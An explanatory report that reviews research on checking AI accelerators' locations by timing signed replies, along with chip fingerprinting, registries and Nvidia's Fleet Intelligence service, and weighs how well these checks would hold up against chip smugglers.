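The formula gives a safe but loose upper limit on the distance. For a round trip of 30 milliseconds it allows up to 3,000 kilometres, but Sheng and colleagues found that the actual distance could be about 400 to 1,500 kilometres. Operators can tighten the estimate by calibrating it against measured signal times between known locations.

In Sheng and colleagues' method, each landmark pings servers at known locations and plots their distance against the round-trip time. It then draws a line along the upper edge of the points, which gives the greatest distance at which a server has replied within a given delay. The line never falls as the delay grows. Sheng and colleagues first used only servers within 2,000 kilometres, then noticed that a more distant machine with an unusually good connection could reply as fast as a nearby one, and the landmark's data would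 not show that this was possible. So they added every server that replied within the same range of delays, wherever it was, including some that were 3,500 kilometres away.

Calibration improved the results. With 450 landmarks, the curve could confirm the locations of 95 per cent of honest machines to within 1,000 kilometres. The figure was about 85 per cent with an older method that fits a straight line to the measurements, and 67 per cent using the raw speed of light in fibre.

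However, this improvement weakens the guarantee. The fibre bound follows from physics, but the curve depends on which connections have been measured from the landmark so far, and someone may later build a faster one. The IAPS design note proposes a curve that about 95 per cent of the observed points fall below, so about one calibration pair in 20 is farther apart than the curve allows. This may be acceptable for a system that prompts inquiries, but an official who wants to claim that a chip cannot be in China should use the fibre bound.

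The curve also has to be based on local, recent measurements. Brass and Aarne give an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A calibration based on American or European connections would be misleading for the Seoul–Shanghai route, and operators would have to recalibrate as networks change.

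### Making sure the right chip replies

A fast reply shows that a chip is nearby only if that chip sent it, so each reply needs a simple kind of attestation. For each ping, the landmark sends a random number that it has not used before, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. A certificate from the manufacturer lets the landmark confirm which chip the key belongs to.

As Kohls and Diaz explain, the random number also protects the timing. Without it, a distant machine could guess when the next ping was due and reply early to make itself look closer. Because the reply must include a signature on the number, the machine cannot prepare it before the ping arrives. The chip does not need an accurate clock, because the landmark times both the sending and the return.

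In most servers, though, the accelerator cannot carry out this exchange alone, because the internet connection is handled by the host CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system. In the IAPS design note, the CPU opens an encrypted connection to the landmark, passes each message to the accelerator, and sends back the signed reply. The owner also has to let the messages through the data centre's firewall, which normally blocks pings from outside.

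The CPU must not be able to sign anything itself. If a smuggler could copy the key to a computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer could reply in 3 milliseconds while the chip worked in Shenzhen. If the key stays inside the chip, a computer in Kuala Lumpur can only forward the message to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, and the extra journey lengthens the round-trip time. According to the design note, newer products that combine the CPU and accelerator offer some extra security because the two parts cannot be far apart.

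The relay also adds delay, because the landmark's clock keeps running while the CPU passes the message on and the accelerator signs it. Each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Kohls and Diaz, who considered a similar cryptographic step between ordinary servers, thought operators could allow for the delay if it was fairly constant across machines. But if the landmark subtracted 5 milliseconds for work that a modified server could do in 1, the owner would gain 4 milliseconds, enough to hide 400 kilometres.

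### Many pings, and the shortest one

A single ping is an unreliable measure of distance because a busy router or a burst of traffic can delay it. Such delays only ever add time, so the shortest of many round trips is the best guide to distance, whereas an average would include the delays. Sheng and colleagues sent 20 pings per measurement and kept the shortest time. The design note also suggests 20, while Kohls and Diaz sent 200.

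Halving the round-trip time is another simplification, because messages often take different routes out and back. Abdou and colleagues give the example of two servers about 950 kilometres apart, with a typical delay of 30 milliseconds in one direction and 16 in the other. Among the 80 pairs of servers they measured, the faster direction took less than three-quarters as long as the slower one in 55 per cent of cases. The distance bound still holds, because the two journeys together must cover the distance twice, but it is looser than it could be. In their example, half the round trip is 23 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 4,600 kilometres, while the faster direction alone would allow 3,200.

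Measuring one direction normally requires both ends to have synchronised clocks, and a smuggler could set the chip's clock to any time that suited. Abdou and colleagues got round this with three servers, which they called verifiers, placed in a triangle around the claimed location. Each verifier in turn sends the machine a signed timestamp, which the machine forwards to all three. A message that goes from verifier 1 to the machine and on to verifier 2 gives the sum of one inward and one outward delay. A message the other way gives a second sum for the same pair, and the verifiers keep the smaller of the two. Three pairs give three sums, which is enough to work out a delay for each verifier. If m<sub>12</sub> is the smaller sum for verifiers 1 and 2, and so on, the delay for verifier 1 is

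x<sub>1</sub> = (m<sub>12</sub> + m<sub>13</sub> − m<sub>23</sub>) ÷ 2.

Only the verifiers' clocks have to agree, and nobody has to trust the machine's.

### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's measurement puts the chip somewhere inside a circle centred on that landmark. If several landmarks measure the same chip, it must be where all the circles overlap. One small circle can be enough to show that a chip is not in China. Checking that the chip is where its owner says requires landmarks surrounding that place, because a single circle extends equally far in every direction from its landmark.

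Sheng and colleagues calculate what they call the uncertainty, the greatest distance the machine could be from its claimed location. Let *a* be the distance from a landmark to the claimed location and *b* the greatest distance at which the machine could be from that landmark, according to the calibration curve. If θ is the direction of a possible error, measured from the line that runs from the landmark through the claimed location, the error in that direction can be at most

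R = √(b² − a² sin² θ) − a cos θ.

Suppose a landmark is 200 kilometres from the claimed location and the machine could be up to 500 kilometres from the landmark. The machine's distance from the claimed location could then be up to 300 kilometres in the direction away from the landmark, and up to 700 kilometres in the direction towards it. A landmark on the opposite side would reduce the larger figure. The system takes the tightest limit in each direction, then reports the largest of these as the uncertainty. It can also discard a share of the tightest limits, in case someone has taken over a few landmarks and is using them to report false times.

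Kohls and Diaz instead look for the most likely position. Their program starts from a guess, compares the distances from that point with the distances the delays suggest, and moves the point until the mismatch is as small as possible. This gives a single point rather than the area where several circles overlap. But a long delay makes the machine seem farther away, so an owner who delays some replies more than others might push the estimate towards a false location. With circles, such delays only enlarge the area where the chip might be. Kohls and Diaz add a confidence score to catch timings that do not fit the claimed locations.

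In the triangle method, three verifiers test whether the machine is inside the triangle they form. They treat the delays as lengths and draw three smaller triangles, each joining the machine to two of the verifiers. The areas of the smaller triangles add up to the area of the large one if the machine is inside it, and to more if it is outside. Abdou and colleagues tried this in April 2013 on 80 computers in the United States and Canada, which formed 34 triangles. Of the claims to be inside a triangle, 146 were true and 2,301 were false.

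After 600 rounds of measurement, the test wrongly rejected 12.3 per cent of the honest machines and accepted about 9 per cent of the false claims. Leaving out honest machines close to the edge of a triangle reduced these error rates to about 2 and 1 per cent, and 10 to 20 rounds were enough to achieve this. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers already knew which claims were true when they chose the best thresholds for each triangle.

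### Checking again over days

A slow connection can last longer than one set of pings, so the IAPS design note proposes repeating the check over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious results persist. Staff could then trace the route the messages took, look up the network address, or ask the internet provider about its connections before opening an investigation. In the measurements by Kohls and Diaz, single runs rejected about 18 per cent of results. In most of the rejected results, more than 80 per cent of the timings were unexpectedly slow, which suggests that bad connections were often the cause. Flagging a chip after one failure would therefore waste a lot of an enforcement agency's time.

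Repeated checks also produce a record of each chip's response times. If a chip has taken 4 milliseconds to reply for a year and suddenly takes 35, somebody may have moved it, although a change in the data centre's network could have the same effect. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which applies timing to websites, notes that a certificate authority can confirm where a server is on the day it issues a certificate, but not where the server will be later. Similarly, a single location check can't establish where a chip will be later.

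### What researchers have measured

Sheng and colleagues ran the larger of the American tests. They used 450 devices from RIPE Atlas, a network for measuring the internet, as stand-ins for machines proving that they were in the United States. They first measured these devices from rented public cloud servers, 34 in the United States, two in Canada and one in Mexico, and also from a subset of 22 of those servers. Then they used 450 RIPE Atlas devices as landmarks. The results below are for machines that did not try to fake their location.

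| Landmarks | Uncertainty under 100 km | Uncertainty under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

They also had 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba claim to be in the United States. All had an uncertainty above 1,000 kilometres, so a limit at that distance caught every false claim. It would also have rejected 5 per cent of the machines whose claimed locations were true with 450 landmarks, and 15 per cent with 37. Raising the limit to 1,500 kilometres cut wrongful rejections to 2 per cent with 450 landmarks, but let a tenth of the false claims through.

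Kohls and Diaz tested their method on Nym, a network of servers that passes messages around to hide who is talking to whom. They located each of 943 servers in Europe from its round-trip times to 40 or 80 others. The median error was 60 kilometres, and using 80 reference servers instead of 40 changed it by less than half a kilometre. The mean error was 178 kilometres, because some estimates were badly wrong. In a simulation of 1,000 servers spread over 15 European countries, the median error was 103 kilometres and the method picked the right country 92 per cent of the time.

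Some of the estimates counted as errors may have been more accurate than the locations they were checked against. Kohls and Diaz had to compare their estimates with the towns that the server operators had entered. When they checked 1,395 European servers against an address database, the country differed for 126, so either the operator or the database was wrong in those cases.

The 60-kilometre figure from Kohls and Diaz and the 100-kilometre figure from Sheng and colleagues measure different things, although the IAPS design note describes the two methods' precision as similar. Kohls and Diaz measured how far their best guess was from the reported location, while Sheng and colleagues measured how far away a machine could possibly be. The second test is much stricter, and even with 450 landmarks, fewer than half of the honest machines had an uncertainty below 100 kilometres. That test is also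 more relevant to export control, because the official wants to know whether the chip could be in a restricted country.

Brass and Aarne's example in the IAPS paper is closer to the smuggling problem but is a much weaker test. In it, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and its location is checked from a single landmark in Osaka. Using public ping data, they took an average one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds from a data centre in Tokyo. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which they took to rule out China, though not quite North Korea. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time would have been 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 kilometres. That area includes Japan and much of China, so the chip would fail the check, but the regulator would not learn which country it was in. Brass and Aarne did not test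 the rule on machines in known locations, so the example has no error rate.

These measurements were made on ordinary servers and small measuring devices, not AI accelerators, and all of them came before Nvidia's own location tool. The RIPE Atlas devices could not run the signing software that Sheng and colleagues had written, so the accuracy figures come from unsigned pings. The route from landmark to data centre would be much the same for a rack of Blackwell chips, but the relay through the host and the signature would add time that these studies did not measure. A delay of 5 milliseconds would add 500 kilometres to the bound. That would hardly matter in Texas, but for the chip in Tokyo it would raise the bound from 933 kilometres to 1,433, far enough from Osaka to include Shanghai.

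## How far can such a location check be trusted?

Timing can locate a well-connected machine whose owner cooperates, but export enforcement requires more. The measurement has to be accurate where networks are poor and borders are close, it has to withstand an owner who wants it to fail, and the chip has to reply at all. These problems are largely separate. A 60-kilometre error on cooperative servers doesn't show how well the check would work against an owner who cheats, and neither accuracy nor resistance to cheating helps locate a chip that can't reply because it is still in its crate.

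### How honest chips fail the check

Ordinary network trouble can only delay replies. It can keep a chip in a permitted country from passing the check, but under the fibre bound it cannot make a chip in China pass. When a reply misses the time limit proposed in Brass and Aarne's IAPS paper, the regulator concludes only that the chip might be in a restricted country. That result becomes a false alarm if someone treats it as evidence of smuggling.

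Repeated pings deal with congestion, which usually passes, but an indirect route may be permanent. Chips in a badly connected data centre will fail the check repeatedly, and those failures will look like stronger evidence than they are. Brass and Aarne concede that it would be very difficult to tell whether the network or the owner caused a vague result.

The number and position of the landmarks can matter more than anything else. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports tests that timed signals to rented GPU servers. For one machine in Sofia, times to 30 landmarks gave a tightest distance limit of 3,168 kilometres. That excluded nine of 11 decoy sites, but Reykjavik was one of the two that remained. For a machine with a B200, the tests used 169 devices from the RIPE Atlas network. A round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds to the nearest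 device put the machine within 79 kilometres of it. Together, the measurements placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and excluded all 11 decoys. For a machine with a V100, an older Nvidia chip, in an area with fewer devices nearby, that figure was 270 kilometres.

Unlike the machines in the earlier studies, these contained AI accelerators, but the timed signals went only as far as the host computer. The results therefore leave out the time a chip would need to sign its reply.

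One of the 169 devices reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far away its registered location was. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to an error in the registered location and discarded the measurement, which the other 168 contradicted. Such an error is more dangerous than congestion because it can let a chip pass when it should fail. It would also be harder to spot with only two or three landmarks in a region, so the network's operator has to verify the locations of its own servers.

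Near a border, even a good measurement may be inconclusive. If a landmark and a chip are both in Gdansk, the reply has to arrive within about 1 millisecond to exclude Kaliningrad. The 0.79 milliseconds measured for the B200 would be just fast enough if the signature took less than 0.2 milliseconds. The V100's nearest reliable landmark gave a limit of 298 kilometres, which would be too wide to exclude Kaliningrad. Seoul is about 40 kilometres from North Korea, so a landmark in the city would need a reply within 0.4 milliseconds.

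A regulator could use other evidence in such cases. Brass and Aarne argue that North Korea is so poorly connected to the internet that a chip there is extremely unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about North Korea's network rather than a proof from physics.

### What a cheat would have to overcome

Researchers developed most timing methods for a milder opponent than the buyer of smuggled chips. According to the IAPS paper, they typically worried about a cloud company moving customers' data abroad to save money, in breach of its contracts. Such a company gains little from cheating and has a reputation to protect. The buyer of a smuggled cluster may have spent $100 million on it and has the hardware in its own building.

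Against such a buyer, the check depends first on the chip's private key staying secret. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) raises the same concern about physical access as the CNAS group, because Nvidia did not design the features that hold the key to resist advanced physical attacks. Both statements can be true, since difficulty matters less to an attacker with a large budget.

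The check also depends on a cautious assumption about how fast signals can travel. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that tampering would expand the area where a chip might be, which would itself look suspicious. That argument holds only if the regulator assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a strict limit that more than half of honest chips might fail. A well-resourced opponent may not be limited to ordinary internet connections, so assuming the slower speed of light in fibre gives up some safety, and using a calibrated curve gives up more. The regulator therefore has to choose between protection against the best-funded cheats and fewer failures among honest owners.

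Scott Best of Rambus, which designs chip-security technology, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that timing measurements also need authentication. Without it, he says, a chip in a private data centre could be misled about which landmark servers it was communicating with.

Brass and Aarne expect the check to deter most smugglers despite these weaknesses, because smugglers would have to keep a false location plausible at every check for as long as they used the chip. They compare it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. The comparison is a bit generous, because one missed email does little harm, whereas a smuggler with a reliable way to cheat could use it for a whole data centre. The private keys are a better obstacle to cheating on that scale, because each chip has its own.

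*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that tamper-proof hardware is the wrong standard and that hardware need only show signs of tampering. It compares this approach to how the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies countries' use of nuclear material. Such hardware can deter smugglers who fear discovery, but not a government that doesn't mind being caught. It also works less well once a chip is in China, because somebody has to examine the hardware to find the signs, and American inspectors have little access there.

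### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics, so that a stolen key would no longer be enough to impersonate it. Even chips of the same model differ slightly when they leave the factory. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used small speed differences between the parts of a graphics processor to tell apart otherwise identical devices through a web browser.

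In Tee and Happel's test program, many parts of the chip race to read a shared counter and add one to it. Slight physical differences affect which part reaches it first, and the order over many rounds serves as the chip's fingerprint. The program also takes a number called a seed, which determines which threads of computation take part and how long each waits, so a different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A landmark would later send one of those seeds, compare the answer with the record, and time the reply. It would use each seed only once, so an old answer could not be reused.

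An experiment tested this method on 24 rented H200s, with ten runs for each of two seeds on every chip, 480 in all. In each set of ten, eight runs formed the record and two were used for testing. The program matched a single test run to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval, 97.3 to 99.5). When it used the better match from two runs, it was right every time, though the confidence interval extended down to 98.5 per cent.

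That is a promising result from a small trial. With 100,000 chips, an error rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 1,200 mistakes in every round of checks, and there would also be more near-matches. Every chip in the test was already in the record, so the program only had to choose the closest of 24. A real system would also have to reject chips it had never seen. Tee and Happel say that someone still needs to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay offer a little evidence on this. They used a different fingerprint, which barely changed during six hours of heavy use on one graphics card. However, they compared chips of different models, which are easier to tell apart than chips of the same model.

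Timing may be the harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a reply takes only about 25 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, less than 1 per cent of that. The landmark's operator would have to know the running time to well within 1 per cent and be confident that nobody could make the program run faster. Tee and Happel recognise the problem, but their experiments measured only how well the program told chips apart. They also have not shown that an attacker would need the chip to predict its answer. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check.

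### What silence means

A smuggler may not need to fake a chip's location, because the chip can simply fail to reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the check works only after someone has installed the chip in a data centre and connected it to a network, so it cannot catch a diversion during shipping or in a warehouse. In the paper's version of the check, BIS would ask exporters or owners to start the pings, so an installed chip would take part only if its owner cooperated.

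A chip may not reply for many innocent reasons, such as being a spare, being out for repair, or waiting for a new building to get electricity. These silences should be temporary, and accelerators are too expensive to leave idle for long. The 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case cost about $50,000 each. If a large batch has still not replied after several months, the owner ought to have an explanation.

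Resale makes a missed location check harder to interpret. A company can lawfully sell used servers to another company in the same country, and the new owner may not know about the check or may have a firewall that blocks it. Until someone contacts the buyer, this looks the same as a sale to a smuggler.

Some organisations keep sensitive systems entirely off the internet, so landmarks can never reach them, and a front company could claim to be doing the same. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, such as the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, answer that these sites can use on-site audits instead. That is a sensible exception, but it means the ping system can't cover every chip on its own.

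### Why a registry helps

A chip's failure to reply is useful evidence of smuggling if the regulator knows which chips should be replying, and the registry that Brass and Aarne proposed would supply that list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has bought 10,000 chips and smugglers have taken 500 of them. All 500 are silent, and so are 5 per cent of the other 9,500, or 475 chips. A silent chip is then about as likely to be smuggled as not. If owners have already reported nine-tenths of the 475 innocent cases to the registry, only about 48 remain unexplained, and smuggled chips account for roughly 91 per cent of all unexplained silences. Smugglers would also file false explanations, so somebody would have to check a sample.

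In the Malaysian case, the broker kept the chips in a data centre for some weeks, so they could have passed the first checks. When they left for China, the replies would have stopped or slowed, and investigators would have had a buyer, an address and an approximate date from the registry. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, workers repacked servers and sent them on, so the chips might never have replied from their declared location. The registry would need a deadline for the first reply to catch this. The dummy servers that allegedly fooled the inspectors would not have passed the location check, since a non-working replica cannot sign a reply. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signed replies during inspections, as a stronger check than serial numbers.

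Keeping the registry accurate would be the difficult part. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald explain that these record cumulative shipments, not what is at a site today. Only certain approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Tracking later sales would also require help from resellers and foreign governments, and some may not provide it. The registry would therefore probably be least complete for chips that have been resold several times, and much of the known smuggling happens at that stage.

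Brass and Aarne point to mobile phones as a precedent. Networks can refuse to connect a phone whose identification number is on a list of stolen devices, so a stolen phone loses most of its value. An accelerator in a private data centre, however, can work without an outside network, so a registry can reveal that it is missing but cannot make it less useful.

For chips that do not reply, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random from the registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. If a tenth of an owner's chips were gone, 22 such requests would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s. BIS could lend a replacement while it examined the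 original. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped label, so Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Nvidia's location tool began as optional software that customers installed themselves, according to TechInformed, but on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, which is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. A front company that poses as something other than a neocloud might fall outside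 the requirement.

### The technical case on each side

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It is now hard to doubt that a basic version is feasible. Nvidia has a working tool, and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster got nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

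A better objection is that the check is untested. Most of the published accuracy figures come from cooperative machines, few of which were anywhere near China. A sceptic can add that the check works best for chips whose owners have nothing to hide, and that the people it is meant to catch can leave their chips offline or attack a key that Nvidia never designed to keep from them. Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, was speaking mainly about devices that locate themselves by radio when he told Semiconductor Engineering that people who wanted to keep using their devices could easily defeat location tracking. His remark does not apply directly to timed replies in a data centre.

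Proponents argue, with good reason, that the check doesn't have to stop every smuggler. At present a smuggler needs a shell company and a few weeks' storage. With signed pings and a registry, the smuggler would have to compromise the chips, keep up a false location, or explain why thousands of expensive processors had stopped responding. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but new to export control, and want to combine it with video and on-site inspections. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, similarly recommend combining pings with a small number of physical inspections. The proponents' argument depends heavily on the registry and on someone following up, because without them a smuggler could ignore the pings at little risk.

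### What a field trial could settle

A trial could answer most of the questions about accuracy. It would need real accelerators sending signed replies from places such as Johor, Hanoi and Gdansk as well as Virginia, and the people scoring the results would need to know the true locations. That would show how often chips fail the check when they are where their owners say they are, how much delay the signature adds and how many landmarks each region needs. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 independent checks without a false alarm. Repeated pings to one building would not count as independent, because they share a connection. Nvidia could supply some of this evidence from the GPUs its tool already covers, if it let outsiders compare the results with confirmed locations.

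The same trial could measure how often, and for how long, chips that haven't been diverted stop responding, which nobody can reliably work out from theory. If 1 per cent of them are silent in a typical month, investigators could follow up every case, but at 20 per cent they would need much better records of which chips are switched off or offline.

Security is harder to test. Hired attackers could find weaknesses, and a quick success would support the sceptics. Their failure would show only that the system had withstood their skills and budget, and a foreign intelligence service may have more of both. A trial with volunteers also can't show whether smugglers would give up, switch to offline data centres or move to countries with poor records.

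Congress has considered a study of some of these points. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) calls for an assessment of possible security mechanisms and their costs, and for recommendations on effective and technically feasible ways to detect smuggling. A desk study could compare the designs but could not supply the missing error rates.

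## What location-checking tools have been built and tested?

Reuters reported in 2025 that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips. Google's task is easier than an export officer's because Google controls the machines and has no reason to falsify their location. The report is good evidence that an owner can track its own chips, but not that a seller can track chips that a buyer wants to hide.

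There are also claims of prototypes that run on Nvidia's H100. The published accuracy studies timed ordinary servers or host computers rather than the chip itself. The prototypes' builders could fill that gap by publishing how long the chip took to sign its reply and how often the check failed at known locations. Showing only that an H100 can return a signed message would add little, since its attestation features already do that.

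GeoComply, which sells location checks to regulated industries, now offers them for AI chips. According to its product page, *Location verification for export controls*, the service uses signal delay to judge whether a chip is in its declared country, and flags signs of a VPN or proxy. Customers set the level of risk that triggers an alert. GeoComply cites more than 15 years of experience, but gives no error rates, test results or names of chip companies that use the service. It also doesn't explain how a chip would prove its identity, which would probably require the chipmaker's help.

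Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is much better documented. Nvidia has published manuals and the source code of the part that customers install. But most of this material is about keeping data centres running, and none of it explains how Nvidia would work out where a chip is.

### What Nvidia demonstrated in December 2025

Reuters gave the first public account in December 2025, when it reported that Nvidia had privately shown customers software that could estimate which country a chip was in. According to TechInformed's summary of the report, customers would install the software, which would combine telemetry (readings that a machine sends about itself) with the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software would build on the confidential computing features of Nvidia's GPUs, which protect data while a chip processes it.

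The detail about signal delay came from Reuters' sources. Nvidia's own statement, quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, described a service for monitoring the "health and inventory" of a customer's chips. Later that month Nvidia announced the service as optional software that could read data from a GPU but not change how it worked, and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. The announcement mentioned location only as a way to group machines on the customer's dashboard and did not mention signal delay.

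The main reason to check a chip's location by timing its replies, rather than by looking up its IP address, is that a VPN cannot make a distant chip reply faster. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* likened the accuracy of Nvidia's tool to that of an IP address lookup. That may be right for machines whose owners aren't disguising their location, but it overlooks the advantage of timing against a VPN. Nvidia loses most of that advantage if its tool relies on the address, or times only the connection to a host computer without involving the chip.

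### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia released the service to all data-centre customers in May 2026, after trials with the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Nvidia offers it free of charge to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-centre GPUs. It works as follows:

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs, and enrols it with Nvidia's service using a digital token.
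2. The agent collects readings from the GPUs, the host computer and the network.
3. It sends health data to Nvidia's cloud service every minute and an inventory every hour, unless the operator changes these intervals.
4. The service analyses the data, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard, including faults, idle chips and machines that are overheating.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects and why. For export enforcement, the most useful items are each GPU's serial number and the server's public IP address. Together they could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company now connects from a Chinese address, if the owner hasn't tried to hide it. But the operator can route the agent's traffic through a proxy, as companies often do for ordinary security reasons, and the data would then reach Nvidia from the proxy's address.

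The list contains no measurement of signal delay. That doesn't rule out timing, because a landmark server measures the delay at its own end and needs only a reply from the machine. But Nvidia has not published how many servers it would use, where they would be, or how it would convert a delay into a distance. It is therefore unclear whether the released product includes the feature that Reuters described.

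The dashboard shows a location label for each machine, called a compute zone, which the operator supplies. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes an early version in which the operator sorted machines into zones such as data centres, states or countries. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a later page of the manual, the operator now gives the zone to the agent, which passes it on, and a machine without one appears as "Unassigned". Zones are useful for organising a company's equipment, but they are weak evidence against smuggling because the operator reports them.

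### What attestation adds, and for which chips

Attestation makes part of the report much harder to forge. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with a key that Nvidia can trace to its root of trust. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day by default, and the operator can request one at any time.

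A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not where the GPU is. A Blackwell chip would pass in Shanghai just as it would in Kuala Lumpur. To get evidence of location, Nvidia would have to time the chip's signed reply to a fresh random number. Fleet Intelligence may already have part of what this timing check needs, since Nvidia's *Usage*, the manual's guide to the agent's commands, mentions a server address for a "nonce", meaning a number used only once.

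Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but does not attest them. This is a serious gap, because Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s, and the broker in the Malaysian case was moving H100s. The limit seems to come from the service rather than the hardware, since the H100 can produce attestations for other purposes. Nvidia might therefore be able to remove it with an update.

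Until then, the service has to rely on a Hopper server's own report of which chips it contains. The agent runs on a computer that the owner controls, and Nvidia describes only the attestation evidence as signed. A dishonest owner could in principle alter the open-source agent to report serial numbers for chips that had already been moved elsewhere. Publishing the code is still reasonable because it lets customers check what the agent sends.

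### From an option to a requirement

In November 2026, Nvidia began to require the tool for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report early that month. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so Nvidia could withhold these benefits from companies that refused to enrol. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to join.

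The announcement of 30 November went further and covered all neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia now called Fleet Intelligence a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of its products, a much stronger claim than it had made in May. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported that neoclouds would have to provide more information about where their chips are for US government audits. TecnoAndroid (2026) noted that Nvidia did not give a start date or say how it would check locations in those audits.

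Some sellers may adopt the tool without much pressure. Earlier in November, BIS had issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules burdened honest customers who had already passed background checks. If promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped those customers get approval, he said, "we're going to do it". CNAS proposed a similar bargain in 2024, in which chips with location verification would get easier treatment. Rudometkin's version works only if BIS gives some weight to the promise.

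The requirement does not cover neoclouds in the United States, or companies anywhere that buy chips mainly for their own use. Smugglers could exploit both gaps. In the Houston case, workers allegedly relabelled chips in American warehouses before exporting them, and the Malaysian shell company could have claimed to be almost any kind of business.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It has not said how many GPUs the new requirement applies to, so the share covered is unknown, but it is probably small, since Nvidia's own cloud operation alone runs hundreds of thousands. Nvidia also has not said how many of the 100,000 are outside the United States or how many support attestation. The figure came out on the same day as the requirement, so most of the GPUs' owners had presumably enrolled by choice. It is therefore evidence that the software works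 at a useful scale for willing customers, but not evidence about smugglers.

### Could it catch a smuggler?

An owner can easily stop the reports. One command removes the agent's enrolment, and the agent then sends Nvidia nothing until someone enrols it again. The operator can also stop the agent or set it to save its data to local files. Nvidia's *Configuration*, the manual's list of settings, includes separate switches for the inventory and for attestation. These options are normal in maintenance software, and a company retiring a server has good reason to use them.

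The agent only reads data, so the GPU keeps running without it. A smuggler who removes the agent loses a dashboard and some fault warnings but no computing power. Nvidia could penalize removal by refusing new orders or repairs to customers whose chips disappear from the service, but it has not announced that it will.

Suppose the Malaysian shell company had enrolled its 2,400 H100s. At eight per server, that is 300 servers, each sending data once a minute. When the broker packed them up for China, Nvidia could have noticed within minutes that all 300 had stopped reporting, which would have been far better than a single inspection. Nvidia would still have needed someone to ask the buyer for an explanation before the shell company disappeared. A more careful broker might have kept sending false reports, since the service does not attest H100s.

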